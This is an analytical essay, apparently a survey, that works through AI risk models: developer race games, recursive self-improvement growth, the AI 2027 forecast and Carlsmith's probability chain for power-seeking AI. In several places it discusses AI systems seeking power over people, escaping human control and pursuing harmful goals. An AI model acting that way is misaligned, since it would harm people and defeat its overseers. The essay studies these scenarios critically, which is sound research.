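*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) replaces the choice between fast and safe with a sliding scale and allows any number of teams, n. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. When µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners. Enmity, e, is how much a team minds losing. A rival's safe success is worth 1 − e to the team, so an enmity of 1 corresponds to w = 0.

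Suppose none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth e if the AI is safe, which has probability s, so the expected gain from the cut is seε/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut only adds a risk ε of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

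Armstrong and his co-authors also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for µ = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0% | 16% | 19% |
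| 5 | 0.4 | 0% | 36% | 39% |

Information increases the danger here because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to compensate by taking risks, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, but not always. When µ = 4, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

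Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, building trust between them and favouring technical approaches in which skimping on safety brings little advantage. Nobody has measured e or µ, so the percentages only illustrate how the factors interact. It would also be hard to keep teams as ignorant as the safest case requires. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues defended that case by arguing that nobody knew how hard AI was to build, but developers can now compare their released models on the same tests.

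### Tan's suicide region

Developers also choose when to deploy. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies this choice with real-options theory, which economists use to analyze irreversible investments that a firm can postpone. Waiting normally has value because the firm learns more before committing. In Tan's model, two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning a system that outperforms people at all cognitive work. The probability π that the AGI is safe rises with the time spent on safety research.

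The leader pays a cost I to deploy an AGI worth V, and the follower gets a share S of that value if the AGI is safe. An unsafe AGI costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)D, is in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. If I = 1, D = 20, π = 0.8 and S = 0, a player prefers leading to following once V exceeds 1.25, but the leader expects to gain from deployment only if V exceeds 6.25. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". At V = 5, for example, the leader expects to lose 1 and the follower expects to lose 4. Doubling D to 40 raises the leader's break-even point to 11.25 but leaves the threshold for preferring to lead at 1.25, so a worse catastrophe widens the region.

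Tan's argument assumes that someone is about to deploy. If both players wait, each gets 0, which is better than losing 1 or 4. A player that trusted its rival to wait would therefore wait too, just as a developer with w = 0.6 would stay safe. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in a 2025 study for the research organisation RAND, found that mutual restraint can be stable when the cost of misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. He explains that they model choices made before a race begins, while he models a race in which the opponent accelerates by default. But a race that has started can still stop if each side has good reason to believe the other will stop. Tan doubts that voluntary pause agreements would work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. That objection is right for a prisoner's dilemma but too strong for his suicide region, where a verified agreement could change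 what the players expect of each other.

Tan prefers policies that change the payoffs. One is a windfall clause, a commitment to share the profits of AGI. In the numerical example, guaranteeing the follower a 44% share means that racing begins only at a value of 11.25, the point at which deployment benefits the two players taken together. Another is liability, which falls on the leader alone and so doesn't cancel out. Tan calculates that it must equal 2D, or 40 in the example, and concedes that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of global ruin. He thinks liability works best against disasters that people would survive, but argues that even partial liability would discourage early deployment.

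His design would need less money than his formula implies. He wants developers to forfeit their collateral if they deploy without independent safety certification, whether or not a disaster follows, but in his formula they forfeit it only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe. If uncertified developers were certain to pay, a penalty of 8 would have the same effect as the formula's uncertain penalty of 40.

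A developer is under more pressure to deploy if it believes its rival is less careful. Suppose it puts its own chance of producing a safe AGI at 80% and its rival's at 75%. Deploying first then avoids an expected loss of 0.05 × 20 = 1, which covers the whole investment, so the developer would race even if the AGI were worth almost nothing. Tan sees this reasoning in statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The reasoning implies that the developers most worried about catastrophe may have the strongest reason to hurry.

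Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a disaster short of global ruin, would not slow the race unless it led to new rules on liability or profit-sharing. He considers only how the disaster would affect beliefs about D, but it might also convince both players that AGI is less likely to be safe. If π fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the value at which racing begins would double to 2.5, so the players would hold back for longer, although still not for long enough.

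### Short races and long ones

In the models so far, developers work out their best choice. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that have earned others more. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some are conditionally safe, meaning they start safe and then copy the rival's last move. Unsafe developers work s times as fast and avoid the cost of safety, but with probability p<sub>r</sub> they suffer a setback that wipes out their earnings.

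In a short race, the final prize matters far more than income along the way. Two unsafe developers reach it s times as fast as two safe ones, so they do better unless p<sub>r</sub> is above 1 − 1/s. But safe work spreads through the population only if p<sub>r</sub> is above 1 − 1/(3s). The 3 arises because an unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one, whereas a safe developer wins half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. If unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. When p<sub>r</sub> is between these thresholds, developers choose unsafe work although they would all earn more by being safe, so regulation helps. Above 78%, they choose safety without regulation, and below 33%, a safety requirement makes them worse off on average.

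In a long race, the income from each round matters more than the prize. With the payoffs Han and his co-authors use, two safe developers earn 1 each per round. Two unsafe developers earn 2 each, or 1.8 on average if the risk of a setback is 10%. If monitors catch unsafe work half the time, and a developer who is caught earns nothing that round, safe work spreads and everybody earns 1, so monitoring has made the developers poorer. Han and his co-authors conclude that policy should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races.

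This conclusion depends on whose gains and losses the model includes. Social welfare is the developers' average payoff, and the worst outcome is that developers lose what they have earned. The analysis also covers setbacks that all the racing developers share, but people outside the race have no payoffs. The advice may suit a technology whose failures ruin companies, but it does not carry over to one that might kill people outside the race.

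### Where the advice conflicts

The two-developer game and Han et al.'s model lead to opposite conclusions about whether to restrain a low-risk race. In the two-developer game, speed has no benefit except victory, so both developers prefer mutual safety at any p above zero. In Han et al.'s model, getting the technology earlier is a benefit in itself, so below a certain risk everyone in the race gains from unsafe work. To choose between these conclusions, a government would have to decide how much having the technology sooner is worth.

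The advice on transparency also conflicts. Armstrong and his co-authors find that knowledge of capabilities adds danger, while Tan recommends monitoring computing power and auditing developers. Much of the disagreement concerns the size of the leader's advantage, because public knowledge of the gap is reassuring when the gap is wide but dangerous when it is narrow. When the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* know each other's capabilities, a leader with an enmity of 1 takes full precautions if it is ahead by at least 1, which happens in a quarter of races between two teams with µ = 2. Tan likewise expects a developer to slow down if monitoring shows that its rival is far behind, but expects a lagging developer to sprint if it learns that its rival is about to deploy.

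A developer with w = 0.6 needs to know how carefully its rival works, which neither result addresses. Inspectors could reassure it without prompting a rush if they confirmed that the rival was keeping to an agreement but did not reveal how capable the rival's systems were.

Limiting each company's resources might reduce the risk or increase it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spreading the same total over more firms shifts resources towards speed and raises the probability of doom if AGI arrives, which supports the case for merging teams. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers that probability depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Above that size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI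 to leave them worse off. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* have no budgets, so that model can't show this effect. A regulator considering a cap on computing power would need to know whether the market is above or below the critical size.

### An experiment with real players

Direct evidence about how people behave in such races is scarce. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race. In every round they chose Safe, which moved them 1 step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The winner received a prize worth £2 but could lose everything in a setback. The risk of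 a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

The data supported none of the main predictions that the two researchers had registered in advance. Participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. Their appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict their choices either. After seeing the first results, the researchers added the 10% version, in which participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

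The rules rewarded an occasional Unsafe choice even in the most dangerous version, so this insensitivity to risk may be less reckless than it looks. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, one Unsafe round was enough to beat an opponent who always chose Safe, and it carried a risk of only 10%. But two players who always chose Unsafe would expect about 7 units each, compared with 59 for two who always chose Safe.

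The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis, and the evidence for it is weak. After a round in which both players chose Safe, a player who was behind was more likely to choose Unsafe than one who was ahead. The difference was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead had a higher estimated chance of choosing it again. The evidence that players responded to each other is much stronger. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were almost twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

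Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these are associations, not proven effects. They also kept the competition the same in every version, so the experiment cannot show that racing made anybody less careful. To test that, researchers could have some participants develop the technology without a rival. The test would also need a setback that hurts both players, since the results of the two-developer game and of Tan's model depend on developers sharing the harm from ruin.

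### What the pauses of 2026 reveal

In 2026, AI developers paused some of their own work and called for coordination. These pauses seem to be evidence against the bleakest models. In the two-developer game, a developer that expects its rival to go fast never gains by staying safe, whatever the risk. A developer that paused while expecting its rivals to continue therefore either accepted a loss or faced a situation different from the game.

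One likely difference is that a leader can pause without losing the race if the pause is shorter than its lead, as in *Racing to the Precipice*. Another is that an accident may harm the developer responsible more than its rivals, through lawsuits, lost customers or new rules. Such private losses don't cancel, and they discourage haste as Tan's liability does. A developer that pauses after its own incident may therefore be protecting itself, and may have no view about the catastrophe that the models describe.

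Calls for coordination are weaker evidence, because a developer gains from its rival's caution whether or not it plans to be cautious too. With p = 0.3 and w = 0, persuading a fast rival to work safely doubles a fast developer's payoff from 0.35 to 0.70. An offer to accept inspections, with a penalty for breaking the agreement, would be stronger evidence, because a developer that planned to cheat would lose by making it.

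Racing is just as hard to interpret. Tan considers the acceleration of AI work in the United States and China consistent with his suicide region, but one would also expect it from developers that think the risk is small. With w = 0.6, a developer that puts the risk at 10% goes fast whatever its rival does, while one that puts it at 30% goes fast only if it doubts the rival's restraint. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know what each developer believed about the risk and about its rivals when it chose. If developers paused for safety work but resumed before finishing it, when a rival caught up, that would also be good evidence of competitive pressure.

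## Models of AI speeding up AI research

In the race models, developers choose how fast to work. Progress may also speed up without that choice, because AI systems do more of the research that produces the next AI systems. Many arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe depend on this loop. Suppose engineers need six months to notice, understand and correct a dangerous fault in a new system. They can fix it before the next generation if generations arrive once a year, but if one arrives every month, they will have built six more by then, perhaps with help from the faulty system.

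Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an acceleration could make misaligned AI more dangerous by leaving less time to put technical and social safeguards in place. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of people losing control. But the growth models include neither accidents nor safeguards. They can show how fast capabilities might rise, while the argument that this increases the danger also requires assuming that AI speeds up safety work less than it speeds up everything else.

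The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. There would be no such explosion if each improvement made the next one much harder to find.

### The condition for acceleration

Economists describe research with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much research work it can do on a fixed stock of computers, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. The growth rate of A is then:

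g = k · R<sup>λ</sup> · A<sup>−β</sup>

Here k is a constant, λ describes how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β describes how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. If AI does all the research and the number of computers stays the same, R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A<sup>λ−β</sup>, so growth accelerates only if λ is larger than β or, for positive β, if the ratio λ/β exceeds 1.

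With β = 1, and a first doubling that takes one year, the equation gives these results:

| λ | Change in growth rate per doubling of A | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | +15% | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | none | 10 years |
| 0.8 | −13% | 20 years |

In the first row, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into less than eight years. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must fail before then. People could still have years of warning with a ratio above 1, since the thousandfold improvement in the first row takes almost six years. With smaller values, such as λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, a ratio of 1.2 raises the growth rate by only 7% per doubling. For the risk argument, the speed of progress when AI takes over the research matters as much as whether the ratio is above 1.

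### Evidence from chess engines

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, estimated the ratio from the history of ordinary software. Its best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Stockfish's developers estimate how much each improvement adds to its playing strength, and Epoch converted each gain into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. It measured research effort by the number of tests run on proposed changes. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports a ratio of about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The threshold of 1 is a little more than one standard error away, so these data cannot rule out acceleration even for chess.

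Epoch's median estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software were all above 1, but none was significantly above 1. For each field, the researchers had only an average rate of improvement over several years, and they measured effort by counting the people who wrote relevant papers. Some of the measures also don't fit the equation. For example, the vision figures measure how efficiently people can train a system, but the equation requires a measure of how much work a system does once it is running.

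For the American economy as a whole, the estimates are far lower, at 0.25 to 0.32, so software may be unusually favourable to self-improvement. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, argues from such evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) find estimates that likewise fall on both sides of 1 for vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and they think the data on research inputs and outputs are too poor to settle the question. I agree, because a count of authors could easily miss a change in how much each author does, and a modest error would move the estimate across 1.

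### Research that waits for computers

Even a good estimate from past software would mislead if AI research needs something that better software can't supply, most obviously computing power for experiments. A thousand excellent researchers sharing one small cluster would spend most of their time waiting to use it.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) therefore treats research effort as a combination of thinking and experimental computing, with a parameter for how easily one can replace the other. Suppose computing power stays fixed while AI multiplies the amount of thinking. If the two are moderately good substitutes and equally important, effort might rise with the square root of thinking, so a hundred times the thinking would give ten times the effort. Growth would then accelerate only if λ/β exceeded 2, and Epoch's uncertainty about whether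 it exceeds 1 would matter little. If they are poor substitutes, effort might be the harmonic mean of the two. Ten times the thinking would then raise effort by about 80%, and even unlimited thinking could not more than double it.

Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's attempt to measure this parameter inconclusive. In defence of rapid progress, Eth and Davidson point out that as algorithms have improved, experiments and training runs have needed less computing power, so the same computers could run more of them. That helps only as long as the experiments worth running stay the same size. If researchers can learn about a frontier system only by training something nearly as large, running more small experiments won't make up for a shortage of computing power.

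Cunningham and colleagues discuss work by Gundlach and co-authors, who found that algorithmic improvements have helped large training runs more than small ones. If this pattern is permanent, software improvements will eventually stop unless computing power grows. But researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because companies were planning large runs. If computing power were fixed, researchers would have a reason to look for other methods, and we can't tell from past improvements how many they would find.

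A company can also buy more computers with the money its AI earns. This second loop can sustain an acceleration even when the software ratio is below 1. But building chip factories and power stations takes years, so this loop would probably leave more time to respond than one that runs through software alone.

### How long would it last?

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disputes the growth assumptions behind the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth, and that physical limits eventually stop it. His example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold, and the law held only because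 firms spent far more on research.

This objection to the equation is weaker than it first appears, because β already represents the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The semiconductor industry had to hire its extra researchers, whereas in the self-improvement model better AI supplies them. The ratio λ/β measures whether it supplies enough. Thorstad knows that many defenders build diminishing returns into their models, and he replies that even a small rate of decline becomes large when compounded over many cycles.

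Thorstad's better argument is that rapid growth may not last, since λ and β may not stay the same while software improves a thousandfold. A famous 1960 model of world population fit past data well and predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026, but growth slowed. Thorstad asks defenders to show that rapid growth would continue over many orders of magnitude, and a ratio estimated from the recent past cannot show that.

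Suppose, to adapt one of Thorstad's examples, that AI can speed up nine-tenths of the work in a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest. The whole process then becomes at most ten times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". A tenfold improvement is little more than three doublings, far short of a singularity. But if it took three months, engineers who needed six months to correct a fault would still be too late. Thorstad's argument therefore weakens predictions of godlike machines much more than it weakens the worry that safeguards will fall behind.

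He also observes that exponential increases in computing power have usually brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings and weather prediction. Whether a gain looks linear depends partly on the scale. A steady gain of 100 chess rating points per year is linear in points but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Self-improvement depends on how much more research each gain allows, whatever units we use for intelligence.

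An acceleration might also stay narrow. AI could become much better at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making training code run faster, without becoming much better at running a business. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. Risk modelers would then have to specify which capabilities the catastrophe requires, because progress in AI research would not imply progress in all of them.

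### Fifteen per cent per point

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure today's feedback loop instead of inferring it from older software. They multiply three quantities: how much algorithms improve with extra research effort, how much capabilities improve with better algorithms, and how much research effort increases with better capabilities. The loop sustains an acceleration if the product exceeds 1.

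For the first part, they take algorithmic efficiency and research inputs to be tripling each year, which gives a return of 1. For the second, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many benchmarks. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The last part, how much each extra point raises research productivity, is the least known, so they calculate how large it must be for each doubling of efficiency to lead to the next. It must be about 15% per point, which compounds over 4.5 points to nearly double research effort.

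Cunningham and colleagues then compare this threshold with what developers report. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey Anthropic published in 2026, its engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point, compounded. They conclude that the loop has not been strong enough to sustain an acceleration, although it seems to be strengthening.

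The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The paper's literature survey includes an estimate that algorithmic efficiency, counting all stages of development, has grown tenfold a year. With the other inputs unchanged, that estimate lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the reported 9% exceeds. An estimate of 2.5-fold a year for the initial training of large models raises the threshold to about 18%. The 9% is also an average over 16 points, so the recent rate may differ. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the rate over those points would have been 19%.

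However, an engineer's productivity is only one input to research, and writing code is only part of an engineer's job. Anthropic also reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Spread over the same 16 points, this would be about 14% per point, even if every line were as useful as before. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing used to run internal coding models rose a hundredfold in six months. That is good evidence that its researchers find the models useful, but we can't tell from it how strong the loop is without knowing the starting share or the resulting discoveries.

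*Economics of recursive self improvement* (METR, 2026), by two of the paper's authors, describes the calibration as "very loose". It finds none of the arguments for an early slowdown overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The model is useful for identifying the missing measurement, which is the gain per point. Developers could estimate this far better by randomly assigning research teams an older or newer AI model than by asking engineers how much faster they feel.

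Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* recommends watching for early signs of acceleration and having robust safeguards in place before AI automates AI research, according to a summary of the report. The second recommendation does not require a precise estimate of how strong the feedback loop will be, which we may not learn until the loop has started. If the loop might move faster than people can correct its faults, safeguards added after it starts would be much less useful.

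### The curve in AI 2027

Some modellers have put dates on the acceleration. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and may then kill everyone. It draws on a model that forecasts when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply.

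One version of the model extends a trend in time horizons. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes successfully 80% of the time. With the forecasters' central values, the horizon starts at 15 minutes in 2025 and takes 4.5 months to double. They gave substantial weight to two possibilities: that the doubling time stays constant, and that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The two curves look like this:

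| Months from start | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

One forecaster required a superhuman coder to have a horizon of ten working years. The faster curve reaches that horizon after about 37 months and the slower one after about 73. The model then shortened these times to account for AI speeding up the research, and added a few months for the system to become cheap.

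A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) and showed that the faster curve becomes infinite at a date that depends only on the initial doubling time and the 10% reduction. In the table this is 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, whether the horizon starts at 15 minutes or at a nanosecond. A 5% reduction would give 90 months, but the forecasters had not varied the 10% in their simulations or explained why they chose it. They had allowed for uncertainty in many other parameters, so the output seemed to reflect all their uncertainty.

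The forecasters conceded several errors and paid titotal $500. Their *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that fixing a bug in the part of the model that handles research speed-ups delayed the median arrival of a superhuman coder by about nine months. This fix and other corrections and improvements together moved one forecaster's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the probability of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

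They still defend a curve that steepens. They argue that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and a horizon that only doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite. This is a fair argument that growth must steepen at some point if such an AI is possible, but it doesn't establish when the steepening begins or give a reason to choose 10% over 5%. They also argue that long tasks have more skills in common, so going from a thousand years to two thousand should be easier than going from one minute to two. That seems plausible, but titotal doubts it for language models, which have many more examples of short tasks than of long ones to learn from.

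### Grading the forecast

Events can contradict a forecast with dates, which gives it a great advantage over the theorems and games. The first check is whether the model would have reproduced the past. titotal found that the model fitted earlier time horizons and plausible research speed-ups badly. The forecasters replied that the bug was largely responsible and that the corrected steepening curve fits much better, while the constant curve fits worse. They also admitted that they had not run this check before publishing and that the good fit was partly luck. Both sides agree that many different curves fit the past data and give very different forecasts.

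The forecasters also hope to learn from intermediate predictions, such as time horizons and how much AI speeds up coding. Comparing events with the scenario's pace can test the starting values and the early rate of progress. If horizons doubled every nine months from the start, the central forecast would be wrong whatever happened later.

Early progress is a poor test of the acceleration, because the two curves hardly differ at first. After a year they reach 1.6 and 1.9 hours, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide. Yet their dates for a superhuman coder are three years apart. Progress that matched the scenario's early pace would therefore do little to confirm its explosive part. Slow early progress would be evidence for later dates, but not for a gentle acceleration once AI does most of the research.

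The absence of a superhuman coder at the end of 2027 would also be weak evidence against the corrected model, which assigned that outcome a probability of 70%. If a sceptic had assigned it, say, 95%, someone who had considered the two equally credible would lower the model's chance of being the better one from 50% to 42%. The evidence against the original model would be stronger, because it assigned the same outcome only 45%, and its chance would fall to 32%.

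Comparing the story's predicted pace with actual progress also cannot test its ending. Even if a superhuman coder arrived on the predicted day, that would not show that it had harmful goals or could defeat the people trying to stop it.

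## Chains of probabilities leading to catastrophe

Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe requires a forecast of AI capabilities, but also estimates of whether powerful systems would pursue harmful goals, whether developers would deploy them anyway, and whether people could regain control. Some researchers arrange these conditions in a chain. They estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier steps have happened, then multiply the probabilities. For example, if there is a 40% chance of rain and a 50% chance that rain would stop the match, there is a 20% chance that rain stops the match.

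### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 caused by AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, using a model of the world accurate enough to represent what they would gain from power over people.

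| Premise, assuming the earlier ones hold | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
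| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives the third premise a lower probability than one might expect from someone worried about AI. A system only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and he expects ordinary testing to reveal many faults, though he thinks it would be very hard to build a system that never seeks power in any situation. Instrumental convergence supports this premise and the next, because it gives a system with a flawed goal a reason to seek power.

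He expects smaller accidents to serve as warnings and companies to want to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes, which counts against the fourth premise. But he also expects the least careful developers to deploy risky systems and others to follow so as not to fall behind. The fifth premise requires much greater harm than the fourth, since a trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and far short of the end of human control.

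In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He seems not to have published new figures for the separate premises. Even if the first two premises were certain, his original figures for the other four would give only 9.9%. A total well above 10% therefore requires either higher probabilities for the later premises or a larger allowance for catastrophes outside the chain than his original percentage point or two.

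Small changes to the premises' probabilities change the result a lot. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises the result from 5% to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8%. Carlsmith's own low and high values gave results from about 1% to about 40%. He also reports that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood, so the 5% is best quoted with that range.

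In 2023 a group of modellers rebuilt the chain as an interactive diagram. Users can replace any of Carlsmith's figures with another number or with a range of values with probabilities attached, and the software carries this uncertainty through to the result. It separates uncertainty about what will happen from disagreement among experts about how likely it is. Users can also blend the result with an outside estimate based on general considerations, such as how often elaborate predictions about the future turn out wrong. With equal weights, a result of 5% from the chain and an outside estimate of 1% combine to give 3%.

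People who worked through the model at a workshop found problems that changing its inputs would not fix. Carlsmith's third premise covers how hard it is to build a safe system, but not whether anyone builds one. If a careful company has a safe system when a reckless rival releases a dangerous one, the safe system might help to contain the other. The probabilities of the later steps therefore depend on whether a safe system exists, which the model does not include. Several participants wanted to split the premise into whether somebody builds a dangerous system and how hard it is to build a safe one. They also found the trillion dollars of damage an awkward milestone, because a system that gained its position legally or by quiet manipulation might do little visible damage before it was too late.

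### When the steps move together

Multiplying gives the right answer only if each probability takes full account of the earlier steps having happened. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, for an average of 0.5. If the three probabilities vary independently, the average of their product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. But a common cause, such as how competent governments are, might make all three high or all three low. Each step would still average 0.5, but the average of the product would be (0.729 + 0.001)/2, or 36.5%.

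A chain can still produce the right answer in the second case if the forecaster raises the probability of each later step to reflect that the earlier ones have happened. The first step has a probability of 50%. If it happens, the world is probably one in which all three probabilities are high, so the probability of the second step rises to 82%. If that happens too, the probability of the third rises to 89%, and the product is again 36.5%. A forecaster who used 50% for every step would get 12.5%, underestimating the risk by about two-thirds.

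Carlsmith warns of this mistake, which is easy to make because it is hard to imagine having learned that the earlier premises are true. To estimate the probability of his fifth premise, one must imagine a world where people failed to heed early warnings and then suffered a trillion dollars of damage. Institutions in that world are probably worse than average, which makes further failure more likely. But such a disaster might also lead to product recalls, new laws or an international ban, which would make further failure less likely. Dependence between steps can therefore lower the risk as well as raise it, and a critic who thinks this dependence makes Carlsmith's figure too low has to argue that the first effect is larger.

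The number of steps also affects the result, since people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. If a forecaster assigns 90% to each of six steps that are in fact certain, these steps alone cut the final probability almost in half. Carlsmith tried a shorter version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He recognises that this is a weak check, because he already knew the answer from the longer version. Shortening a chain can also mislead, since a single broad premise can hide several things that all have to go wrong. The argument has no natural number of steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), for instance, covers much the same argument but includes a separate claim that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

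### How Bates gets 1.6%

Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, used Carlsmith's chain to reach a much lower figure. He surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. They estimated the probability of each step in a modified chain that assumes AGI is invented and leaves out deliberate misuse. Multiplying their average answers gives a risk of 18.7%.

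Bates then generated 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each step of each forecast, he picked one of the survey answers at random, so a single forecast might combine one person's view of alignment with another's view of containment. About half of the resulting risks were below 3%, while around 5% were 50% or higher. Their geometric mean, which is the 5,000th root of their product, was about 1.6%. For two numbers, the geometric mean is the square root of their product, so the geometric mean of 1% and 81% is 9%, whereas their ordinary average is 41%.

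Bates took the method from a paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on why we see no alien civilisations. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the universe contains ten billion other civilisations or none. The average number would be five billion, but finding none would not be puzzling. Bates argues that an average risk is misleading in a similar way. A single very low probability in a chain makes the whole product tiny, and high probabilities elsewhere can't make up for it, because none can exceed 100%. He concludes that, more likely than not, we live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

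Critics reject the geometric mean here because it is not the probability of a catastrophe. With the civilisations, the question was how likely it is that there are none, and the average number doesn't give that probability. Each of Bates's 5,000 results, however, is already a probability, so the overall chance of catastrophe is their ordinary average.

For example, suppose a coin toss decides which of two bags you draw a ball from. One bag has 1 red ball in 100 and the other has 81 in 100. Your chance of drawing red is 41%. A bookmaker who used the geometric mean of the two bags' probabilities, 9%, would charge £9 for a ticket that pays £100 if the ball is red, and would lose £32 per ticket on average. The same method gives a probability of about 43% for not drawing red, so the two probabilities add up to only 52%.

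The geometric mean also does not reflect dependence between steps. In the earlier three-step example, it is 2.7% whether the probabilities vary independently or together, but the risk is nearly three times as high when they vary together.

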